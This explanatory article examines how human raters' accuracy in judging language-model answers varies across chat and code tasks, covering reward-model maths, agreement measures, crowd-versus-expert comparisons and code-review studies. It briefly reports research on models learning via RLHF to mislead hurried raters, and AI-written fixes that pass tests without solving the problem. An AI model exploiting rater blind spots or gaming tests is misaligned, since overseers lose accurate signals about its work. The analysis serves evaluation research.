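# How rater accuracy falls as tasks demand more expertise

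## How raters are used and how their accuracy is measured

Developers train and rank language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and votes for the one they think is better, and the vote becomes training data. Meta collected more than a million such votes for one family of models, according to *Llama 2* (2023). A rater's accuracy is the share of their judgments that match a verdict taken as correct.

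Raters are often not specialists. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, surveyed 21 of the people who compared summaries for them, and one had a doctorate. Comparing two summaries of a Reddit post doesn't require a doctorate, but developers also want models that write proofs and diagnose patients. On those tasks, a non-expert (a rater without professional or doctoral-level training in the subject) may be unable to tell which of two answers is right.

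### From votes to a trained model

The standard method for turning votes into a better model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that has already learned to imitate answers written by people. Good written answers are expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the developer has the model produce several answers to one prompt and asks a rater to rank them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to do this for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

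The model will produce far more answers during training than anyone could read, so the developer next trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the votes. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry formula connects rewards to votes:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring A. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher and 88% if it is two points higher. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the average of −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all the votes. A vote changes the rewards a lot if the reward model gave it a low probability, and very little if the probability was high. Adding ten points to every answer's reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other rewards. Conversely,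 if 75% of raters prefer A, the fitted difference in rewards is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Reward models make mistakes, so the language model can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the score, β log(π_new/π_start), where π_new and π_start are the probabilities of the answer under the current model and under the model before this step. The penalty limits how much the model changes, but the raters' votes still determine the direction of the change.

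RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also describes a newer method that bases the reward on a check of the answer itself. This works for verifiable tasks, such as code with tests or a formal proof. Tasks that no program can check still rely on human votes, and those are also the tasks where a rater's mistake is hardest to catch.

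### What looks better and what is better

Liu, Shi and Sun take a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human votes on model answers. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it's good to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct. But a rater who knew nothing about South Africa might well have voted the same way, because the second answer is longer and sounds more careful. The reward model receives the same vote whether or not the rater knew the answer. If the two names were swapped, a rater who judged by length and tone would prefer the wrong answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference votes are not ground truth, and mentions length and confidence as the two temptations for raters.

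Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested raters before and after a model was trained with RLHF. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* distinguishes three rewards. The first is what the developer wants, such as correctness as judged by experts with no time limit. The second is the rating an individual person gives under time pressure. The third is the reward model's imitation of such ratings, and training optimises only this one. Any difference between the person's ratings and what the developer wants is therefore passed on to the reward model.

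The harm from rater error depends on the kind of error. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless rater as someone who flips a coin on some share of the pairs. Suppose 80% of careful votes would go to the better answer and half of all votes are coin flips. The better answer then gets 65% of the votes, and the fitted difference in reward shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. The signal is weaker but still favours the better answer, and more votes will make the estimate more precise. Now suppose 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer. The fitted difference is then 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer, and more votes would only make that estimate more precise. This error is systematic, meaning that raters share it and it favours one kind of answer. An average accuracy above 50% doesn't rule it out, since the same people can be right on most prompts and consistently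 wrong on the ones where the false answer sounds better.

### Four measurements under one name

Studies report four different measures that they call "accuracy" or leave readers to interpret as accuracy. Three of them need a reference label, which is a verdict the study treats as correct, whether from a test, a proof checker, an answer key or an expert panel.

| Measurement | What the person does | What counts as a success | Score from pure guessing |
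| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering | Solves the question without seeing a model's answer | The solution matches the reference label | 25% with four options |
| Judging | Reads one answer and accepts or rejects it | The verdict matches the reference label | 50% if half the answers are right |
| Comparing | Reads two answers and picks the better | The choice matches the reference label | 50% |
| Agreeing | Judges or compares, as does a second rater | The two verdicts are the same | 50% with two options in equal use |

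RLHF depends on comparing, and the other three tasks are stand-ins for it, some better than others. Answering is a poor stand-in because being able to solve a problem is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing solutions well. People can recognise a solution they would never have found, and they can be persuaded by a fluent argument to reject one they could have found alone. Judging is closer, but it mixes two errors with different consequences, rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that a rater accepts.

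Agreement is a popular measure because it needs no reference label, but it is also the easiest to misread. Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. The higher figure probably doesn't mean that skipping the test made people better judges. Stiennon and colleagues use the term "labeler accuracy" for agreement with the researchers, which was 77% on one set of summaries where the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. There may be no better standard for judging summaries. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 paper on the same method, warns of a related problem when a finished model is tested on the raters who trained it. High marks show that the model has fitted those raters, but not whether the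 raters' judgments capture what the developers care about.

### Correcting for guessing

A score of 60% is modest on a two-option question and quite good on a four-option one. The usual correction imagines a person who knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, so that accuracy = k + (1 − k) × chance. *Categorizing and comparing psychophysical detection strategies based on biomechanical responses*, a study of how people sense slight disturbances of their posture, uses the two-option version. Solving for k gives

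corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

After correction for guessing, a score of 75% becomes 0.50 with two options and 0.67 with four. A score of 60% on two options and a score of 40% on four both become 0.20. A score of 40% on two options becomes −0.20, and if the sample is large enough to rule out bad luck, something is leading raters towards the wrong answer. The correction uses a crude model in which raters either know the answer or guess, when in fact they have hunches of every strength. The corrected score is therefore best read as a common scale for comparing tasks with different numbers of options.

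Agreement between raters also needs to be corrected for chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines Cohen's kappa as (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each verdict. When ties are allowed, the correction therefore depends on how often raters call them. In *UltraFeedback* (2023), human raters with three choices agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 33% for random votes. This gives a kappa of 0.40, the same as 70% agreement between two options. But the 33% figure assumes that raters call ties a third of the time. In *HREF* (2024), a study of how well models follow instructions, raters called ties in 4.9% of judgments. If ties were that rare and the other votes were evenly split, two people voting at random would agree about 45% of the time, and 60% agreement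 would give a kappa of only 0.27.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose two raters each pick the better of two answers with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

so p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1))/2. At 70% agreement the square root is about 0.63 and p is about 0.82. The equation has a second solution, 0.18, because raters who are usually wrong agree just as often as raters who are usually right. Choosing 0.82 already assumes that people do better than chance.

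Data from Stiennon and colleagues allow a rough test of the independence assumption. Their raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, which implies a p of 0.83, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies 0.84. If errors were independent, the majority verdict of three raters should match a researcher's verdict about 79% of the time. The actual figure was fairly close at 77%, up from 72% for a single rater. However, the researchers had trained these raters to judge as they did, and a mistake common to both groups would not show up in these figures.

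Shared mistakes are the serious problem. Suppose that on 20% of pairs both raters choose the same wrong answer, for example because it is longer, and that on the remaining pairs each rater is independently right 75% of the time. They agree on 0.20 + 0.80 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = 70% of pairs. Each rater's accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, but the formula would give 82%. If the shared mistakes cover 30% of pairs and agreement stays at 70%, accuracy is about 48%, slightly worse than chance.

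When Wen and colleagues had people judge computer programs, the raters' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63 and with the programs' actual correctness at 0.49. If the raters had erred independently, their verdicts would have correlated with each other at only about 0.24 (0.49²). The raters were responding to the same things in the programs, and much of what they responded to was something other than correctness.

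Uneven difficulty also inflates the estimate, even when no question misleads the raters. If half the pairs are obvious and the other half are coin flips, raters agree 75% of the time and are right 75% of the time, but the formula gives an accuracy of 85%. The converted figure is therefore normally a ceiling. A slightly looser ceiling doesn't require assuming that raters err independently. Whenever two raters disagree about which of two answers is correct, one of them is wrong, so 30% disagreement means an average error rate of at least 15% and an accuracy of at most 85%. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013), which deals with people marking up images, describes a similar bound on error, due to Smyth. Agreement alone doesn't guarantee a similarly useful minimum, since average accuracy could be as low as 15% with 70% agreement.

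### From acceptance rates to comparisons

Many studies show raters one answer at a time, and turning their results into an accuracy for comparisons takes some signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception. The idea is that each answer makes an impression of a certain strength on the rater. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The rater accepts whatever exceeds some personal threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, as

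d′ = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For a rater who accepts 80% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.45) is −0.13, so d′ is 0.97.

In a pairwise comparison the threshold doesn't matter, because the rater picks the answer that makes the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions has a mean of d′ and, since both are noisy, a standard deviation of √2. The rater therefore picks the right answer with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. Here that's Φ(0.68), or about 75%. When the same rater judges single answers, half of which are right, the change of task alone lowers accuracy by more than seven points, to 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.45)/2 = 67.5%, by the formula in the University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*.

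A second, more lenient rater might accept 95% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones. This rater's accuracy on single answers is lower, at 60%, but d′ is still 0.97 and expected accuracy in comparisons is still 75%. If nine in ten answers in the test are right, the lenient rater scores 88% and the stricter one 78%. Either of two equally perceptive raters can therefore have the higher raw accuracy, depending on the share of right answers in the test. If a study reports raw accuracy without both acceptance rates, readers can't convert it to expected accuracy in comparisons.

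The conversion assumes bell curves of equal width, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption "particularly suspect". It also treats the rater's impressions of two answers to the same prompt as independent, although one answer may expose the other's error or make it look dull. A converted 75% is a reasonable estimate of what a direct measurement would find, but a direct measurement is better.

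### What else varies between studies

Studies seldom differ only in expertise, and differences in time can also affect accuracy. The raters in *HREF* spent about three minutes on each comparison. Wen and colleagues allowed ten minutes for a program and three minutes for a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which is too long to read properly in that time. Their correct labels came from people without a time limit, so some of the measured error is due to haste.

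The same study let raters write and run their own tests when judging programs. In a pilot, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark's own suite averaged 34.

Studies also paid raters differently. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, however many comparisons a rater finished. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one, which gives raters a reason to check their work. Bonuses require some way of telling careful work from careless work. In Liu and colleagues' coin-flip model, this fails when careful raters would split evenly on a pair, because their votes look the same as coin flips.

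How much the two answers differ may matter as much as anything about the rater. In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. The researchers' agreement with one another varied almost as much, from 65% to 80%, and reached about 95% on pairs they had discussed.

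Hard pairs are common when models are closely matched. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) estimates that it takes about 2.63/δ² votes to reliably determine which of two models people prefer, where δ is the preferred model's share of the votes minus one half. A 56–44 split needs around 731 votes. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes had split 60–40 or closer. An expert comparing two strong models could easily have the same accuracy as a lay person comparing a strong model with a weak one.

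## Everyday chat: crowds and experts pick different winners

Crowds and experts often disagree about everyday chat, even though many requests are for something like a recipe, a holiday plan or a polite email, and judging the answers takes little specialist knowledge. If raters went wrong only because they lacked expertise, the two groups should agree more about chat than about anything else. But everyday chat rarely comes with an answer key, so most studies of it measure agreement or preference, which can't show who is right when the groups disagree.

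### Two pools of raters, the same answers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) makes the most direct comparison, using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and two experts (people who passed a screening for knowledge of the subject) judged each pair. A pool of two has no majority when its members disagree, so the main analysis keeps only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowdworkers' verdict differed from the experts' on 23.6% of these pairs. The two pools picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one pool picked a winner and the other called a tie.

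Those 2,885 pairs are probably easier than average because each pool agreed internally, so Jha treats 9.2% as a floor. Over the whole dataset, the figure depends heavily on how split votes are counted. If a split counts as a tie, the pools pick opposite winners on only 2.5% of pairs, but these are the same 265 or so pairs divided by a larger total. If the first answer wins whenever at least one rater chose it, the figure is 29.8%. Split votes are common, with the two experts disagreeing on 50.1% of pairs. An expert's verdict on a chat answer is therefore a poor reference label, and the 9.2% is not the crowd's error rate.

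Chance could produce much of that 9.2%. Suppose all four raters are equally skilled, each independently picks the better answer 82% of the time, and nobody calls ties. When both pools are unanimous, they would still name opposite winners about 9% of the time. Jha's second dataset also suggests this. It comes from MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions for chat models, and compares the benchmark's authors with experts they recruited. Neither group was a crowd, yet they named opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 comparisons with no internal splits.

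Crowds and experts probably have somewhat different tastes, but the difference is much smaller than their disagreement on individual pairs would suggest. When Jha replaced the expert labels with crowd labels, the six models' win rates changed by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Each model appears in about 3,500 pairs, so random disagreement alone would typically shift a win rate by about one point.

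### Identical rankings from different labels

Despite all this, both pools ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order. A win rate is an average over thousands of comparisons, and the wins a model loses when the raters change are often offset by wins it gains on other prompts. Two neighbouring models swap ranks only if changing the raters shifts their win rates relative to each other by more than the gap between them. That relative shift had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and the gaps in Jha's ranking were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points.

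The two models separated by 0.8 points could easily have swapped places. When Jha repeatedly resampled the pairs of answers and recomputed both rankings, at least one model changed places 28% of the time. Larger leaderboards have more models in the same range, so the gaps between them are smaller. Assuming evenly spaced models, Jha estimates that changing raters would alter the order of a ten-model leaderboard 86% of the time and that of a twenty-model leaderboard almost always.

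A reward model is trained on individual votes, not win rates, and learns from them which features of an answer make people choose it. Suppose a crowd wrongly prefers model A's longer answers on ten questions about medicines and model B's more confident answers on ten questions about tenancy law. Each model wins ten of the twenty comparisons, so their win rates are the same as if the crowd had been right every time. But the reward model has been trained on ten votes for longer medical answers and ten for more confident legal ones, and it will pass both preferences on to the language model.

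Reversals that follow no pattern do less harm, because a reward model also averages over similar examples. Jha expects reward models to inherit the disagreement between the pools but didn't train one to test this. The published figures don't show how much of the 9.2% follows a pattern, which would be the most useful thing to know here.

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of people, and they check them by how often they match human labels. Jha ran three open-weight models on 2,500 of the MultiPref pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. When a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, it matched the crowd's majority more often than the experts'. One Qwen model matched the crowd 53.8% of the time and the experts 46.9%, and the gaps for the other two judges were 5.2 and 3.7 points. When all pairs are counted, the gap shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and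 for two of the judges the range of uncertainty reaches zero. One possible cause is that the judges' training data came from crowdworkers, but nobody has tested this. Whatever the cause, a developer will probably get a slightly better score by validating a judge against crowd labels than against expert labels.

### No easier when the models are far apart

Crowds and experts disagreed about as often when two models differed widely in quality as when they were closely matched. Jha sorted the MultiPref pairs into thirds by the difference in quality between the two models. Crowd and expert verdicts differed on 48.1% of pairs in the most closely matched third, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% in the most unequal third. (These figures are higher than 23.6% because they include pairs on which the crowd or the experts were split among themselves.) This counts against any simple claim that judgments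 get steadily worse as comparisons get harder.

I would not lean on that result too heavily if it stood alone.

The quality gap is measured between models rather than individual answers, and a strong model and a weak one may write equally good birthday poems. A tie-break rule also decided many of the labels, which adds noise that could hide a trend. Stiennon and colleagues found higher agreement on easier pairs of summaries, so the flat pattern may be specific to chat or to this dataset.

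### Expert prompts on Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has collected more than 5.5 million votes on text answers since 2023 (Gostev, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*, 2026). Visitors write their own prompts, and in November 2025 the site added a separate leaderboard for expert ones. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model classifies each prompt, without seeing the answers, by whether an expert is likely to have written it. About 5.5% of prompts qualify. One of them asks about the communication failures behind a rail incident in which a track crew reported "Clear on Main" while still occupying the line. Nobody checks voters' credentials, and LMArena expects the model's labels to be noisier than human experts' judgments.

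Some models do much better on general prompts than on expert prompts, or the reverse. In Arena's *Studying the Frontier*, a December 2025 analysis of 139 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general prompts and 1545 on expert prompts, while xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 1465 and 1440. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, so Grok would be expected to win about 51% of decisive votes between the two on general prompts, and Opus about 65% on expert prompts. The top 30 models are also further apart on expert prompts, where they span 84 points, compared with an average of 56 points in equally large random samples of all prompts.

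Arena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate rater skill, because the prompts change along with the voters. Expert prompts contain a larger share of mathematics, for example, and Opus may write better answers to difficult questions, in which case lay voters might have noticed too. Isolating rater skill requires crowds and experts to vote on the same answers, as they do in MultiPref.

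Newer Arena data has the same limitation. Arena's voters can reject both answers, and Gostev reports that in contests between the 25 strongest models, the rate at which they did so fell from about 17–20% before reasoning models appeared to about 9%. On expert software prompts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. People who write expert prompts seem harder to satisfy, but they also ask for harder things. Gostev also warns that the requests have changed over the years.

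*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 108,176 votes cast in the chat application of Scale, a company that supplies training data, and took voters' professions from their résumés. Knowing a voter's profession improved predictions of which model they would prefer, even after the analysis allowed for the topic of the prompt. In 32,535 contests about coding, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models higher than other voters did. Allowing for topic comes closer to separating the voter's effect from the prompt's, but engineers and amateurs still ask different questions within one topic. Engineers ask more about managing large clusters of servers, for instance. With this many votes, a statistical test can also detect a difference too small to matter.

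### Close models or poor raters?

Two models can have nearly equal scores because their answers are about equally good, or because voters can't tell which answers are better. Vote share alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, however many people vote.

A study that finds no preference between two models is weak evidence that they are equal, because small preferences take many votes to detect. Under Lee's sample-size rule, detecting a win rate that differs from 50% by δ takes 2.63/δ² votes. The rule assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are tied and a 90% chance of detecting a real preference. To meet both conditions, δ must be at least 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors. With n votes, the standard error of a share near one half is 1/(2√n), so n must be at least 3.24²/(4δ²), or 2.63/δ². Detecting a 56% win rate therefore takes 731 votes, and a study with 500 would miss it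 about one time in four.

Now suppose model A really gives the better answer on a share q of prompts, and raters pick the better answer with probability p, whichever model wrote it. A's expected margin is then

δ = (2p − 1)(q − ½)

where 2p − 1 is rater accuracy corrected for guessing. Perfect raters produce a 56–44 split if A is better on 56% of prompts. Raters who are right only 57.5% of the time produce the same split if A is better on 90% of prompts. Collecting 731 votes would establish in both cases that people prefer A, and would leave the developer no wiser about whether the models are close or the raters are poor.

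Having two people judge the same answers helps tell the perfect raters from the poor ones. The perfect raters would always agree, while the poor ones would agree about 51% of the time if their errors were independent. Arena can't easily run this check because most pairs of answers get a single vote, since its users seldom submit the same prompt twice.

Less accurate raters must also cast more votes to distinguish a given pair of models. The number needed is proportional to 1/(2p − 1)², so raters who are right 75% of the time must cast four times as many votes as perfect raters, and raters who are right 60% of the time must cast 25 times as many. If p is below one half, δ changes sign and the votes favour the worse model.

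Most of the well-sampled Arena pairs that Lee examined were easy to separate, with a median margin of 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect. Margins of 0.10 or less were about as common on MT-Bench (3 of 15 pairs) as on Arena, but they made up 41% of comparisons on BigCodeArena, a site for judging code. The near-tied pairs on MT-Bench had a median margin of 0.037, which would take almost 1,900 votes to detect. These vote counts are a best case because the calculation discards ties. By the same calculation, telling Opus and Grok apart would take around 51,000 votes based on their general scores, but only about 120 based on their expert scores. The expert scores could be easier to separate because the answers differ more, because the voters are more perceptive, or both.

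### What a chat vote leaves out

Everyday chat does contain many factual claims, which can be right or wrong. In July 2026, Arena reported that it had used AI search agents to check more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 of its text contests, and that 87% of the claims were true. Answers contained about five checkable claims on average. If errors were spread randomly across answers, about half of the answers with five claims would include at least one false claim.

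Models that voters preferred were only slightly more factual than the others, and Arena describes the preference and factuality scores as "largely orthogonal". Voters may not be entirely at fault, since a model that refuses to answer makes no false claims but isn't useful. But a long, detailed answer can also win because it looks thorough, even if some of its claims are wrong, and most people won't check several claims before voting. The comparison uses models' average scores, so it doesn't show how often voters chose the less accurate of two answers.

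When groups of raters rank chat models differently, the cause can be taste rather than expertise. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain for the HUMAINE project, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two of 28 models for at least three turns, and then compared the models on four qualities and overall. Age affected the rankings more than ethnicity or politics did. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over, though neither group is obviously more expert than the other.

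Participants called a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner, but 65% of the time on "trust, ethics and safety". Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little evidence for judging this quality. A chat about football, for example, seldom tests a model's ethics. The pairing algorithm also favoured contests with uncertain outcomes, which probably raised the number of ties on every quality.

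Together, the two rates mean that in at least 55% of comparisons, people picked an overall winner but saw no difference in trustworthiness. In those comparisons, the overall vote reflects other qualities, such as tone or level of detail, and doesn't show which model deserves more trust. RLHF normally trains on that vote, so it rewards those qualities.

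## Code: judging programs with and without running them

A rater of a chat answer usually has only the answer to judge by, but a rater of code can also run the code. The rater may also have tests, which are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Reading the code, running it and testing it each reveal different faults.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should open only files in a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". It behaves correctly if a rater tries it on one file inside the folder and one somewhere else. But the path of a folder called /safedir-old starts with the same characters, so the function would open files there too. A careful reader could spot this, but a test would catch it only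 if the test's author had thought of such a folder.

Reading the code is less useful for judging a web page. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows two models' code for a picture gallery, and both versions look reasonable as text. When they run, one displays a neat grid of pictures and the other falls short. A test for this would be hard to write because someone would first have to define "neat".

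### Agreement after running the code

BigCodeArena is a public site where visitors ask for a program and compare two models' attempts. The site runs both programs, and visitors can click around in the results or edit the code before they vote. In five months it collected more than 14,000 conversations. Zhuo and colleagues kept 4,731 votes from the longer conversations in which the code had run.

To check the votes, two programmers with more than five years' experience relabeled 470 sessions without seeing the original verdicts. They had to run all the code, try out the results and vote within ten minutes. One agreed with the original vote 80.4% of the time (kappa 0.61) and the other 86.0% (0.72), and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time (0.67). These kappas imply that random votes would agree about half the time, as they would if two options were used equally often, so the comparison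 probably included few ties.

This measures agreement and doesn't show that lay people judge code as well as experts do. The original voters included 15 volunteers recruited for their programming expertise, 12 of whom had at least three years' experience with Python.

Running the code probably raises agreement because both raters can see what the program does. People who only read a program have to work out what it will do, and they make different mistakes. If they run it and a button does nothing, they both see that. Zhuo and colleagues didn't collect votes from people who had only read the code, but they ran a similar test on language models. They asked 15 models to predict the human vote, first from the code alone and then with screenshots and other output. The output improved the predictions of 13 models, with GPT-4o rising from 54.6% to 63.8%, but one model fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.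 The human voters had seen the output too, so some of the improvement may come simply from giving the models the same information.

Raters who see the same output also overlook the same faults, so they will agree on a faulty program if neither of them triggers the fault. On BigCodeArena, 72% of the recorded interactions with running programs lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. In 30 seconds, a rater can see whether a game starts, but not whether it still works after an hour.

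If the two programmers erred independently, 83.2% agreement would imply an accuracy of about 91%. But if in 15% of pairs both chose a better-looking program with a serious fault that neither triggered, the same agreement would imply an accuracy of only about 76%. Raters who run code can still misjudge it, even when they know they are judging correctness. The student programmers in Wen and colleagues' study had an error rate of 31.3%.

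### Bugs that reviewers miss

Researchers can count the faults that reviewers miss only if they know where the faults are. McAleese and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and record each one. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and consult reference manuals.

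ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of code, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. They did so even though the contractors had been asked to choose bugs hard enough that a model critic missed them at least once in three attempts. In blind comparisons, contractors preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues give three reasons for the reviewers' weaker results, in order of importance: the reviews were short, the reviewers sometimes lacked specific knowledge (such as how a particular Python library behaves), and some bugs were very hard to find. If that order is right, more expert raters would close only part of the gap, because the main problem was that people stopped looking too soon.

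The results were less lopsided for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, where contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. But human raters had already caught all of these bugs, which is how the researchers knew about them, so the sample makes people look better at finding bugs than they are.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone, and other contractors preferred the assisted reviews 60% of the time. The assisted reviews also contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own critiques. The paper acknowledges that raters sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about a bug that didn't exist.

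A smaller experiment in the same work most closely resembles the comparisons used in RLHF. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a competition problem had passed its tests, without running any code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early model did not help significantly. ChatGPT rarely solved the hard problems, so the researchers had to sample many solutions to find one that passed. They paired these with failing solutions whose bugs the critic also missed. This is a real decline in accuracy, measured against a reference label, although raters who could run the code would presumably have done better.

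More recent research also finds that model critiques are of limited help with serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with or without a review written by a language model. Those who had the model's review found more minor issues but no more severe ones, and they were no faster or more confident. The model's comments redirected their attention, which is a drawback if reviewers end up focusing on minor issues.

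Experts' reviews are also incomplete. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares human and ChatGPT reviews of 179 changes to open-source projects. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the points that the human reviewers did, but it also raised many that they hadn't, and about 40% of those were meaningful. If the researchers had used the human comments as the reference label, they would have counted even the meaningful ones as false alarms.

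### When the tests are the weaker judge

Tests seem to avoid the limits of human reviewers, and for many programs they are the best reference label available. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, asks a model to fix real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that the tests for each problem fail before the original human fix and pass after it. A model's fix counts as correct if it also passes them.

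METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares these tests with expert judgment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

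The maintainers approved 68% of those human-written changes, so their verdicts are noisy. METR adjusts for this by dividing the models' approval rates by 0.68. If maintainers approve 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

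The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of the bad ones, the share of good changes in the example would be (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, so the adjustment may overstate the models' performance. But the models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer can revise a change after feedback. METR also stresses that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

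Some of the rejections were about style, which tests aren't meant to check. But according to The Decoder's summary, many were for functional errors, where the change passed the tests without fixing the underlying problem. Other changes broke code elsewhere in the project. The maintainers found these faults even though they couldn't run the tests themselves and METR had told them the changes had passed.

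When a change failed the tests, the maintainers nearly always agreed that it was bad. They reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one problem. Tests are therefore much more reliable when they reject a change than when they accept one, which is a problem if developers use them as a training signal.

Writing down everything a maintainer would check takes a lot of expert time. According to AI Beat (2026), more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each building tasks for FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition. The benchmark's rubrics cover six aspects of a change, including whether it risks breaking existing features.

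### Taste among working programs

The maintainers rejected a third of the accepted human changes, which may have been because they make many mistakes or because they have different standards. METR's data suggest that standards are partly the reason, since the maintainers rated about 85% of those changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable.

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues studied taste separately from correctness in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026). They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in how many comments they contain, how finely they are divided into functions, how readable they are, or how much time and memory they need. For each pair, three experts from a pool of 73 rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

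Two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average. Ratings chosen at random, with all six equally likely, would differ by an average of 1.94. The experts disagreed most about comments (1.93) and least about readability (1.49). For one program that generates Fibonacci numbers, one expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, and the other two clearly preferred the sparse one.

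The experts disagreed because they had different preferences, not because they missed the differences between programs. To qualify, they had to identify which program had more comments, more functions or greater complexity in all eight trial pairs, and the main task told them how the two programs differed. The choice between a fast program and a simple one is less purely a matter of taste than the others, since a slow program can fail on large inputs, but experts may reasonably expect different inputs.

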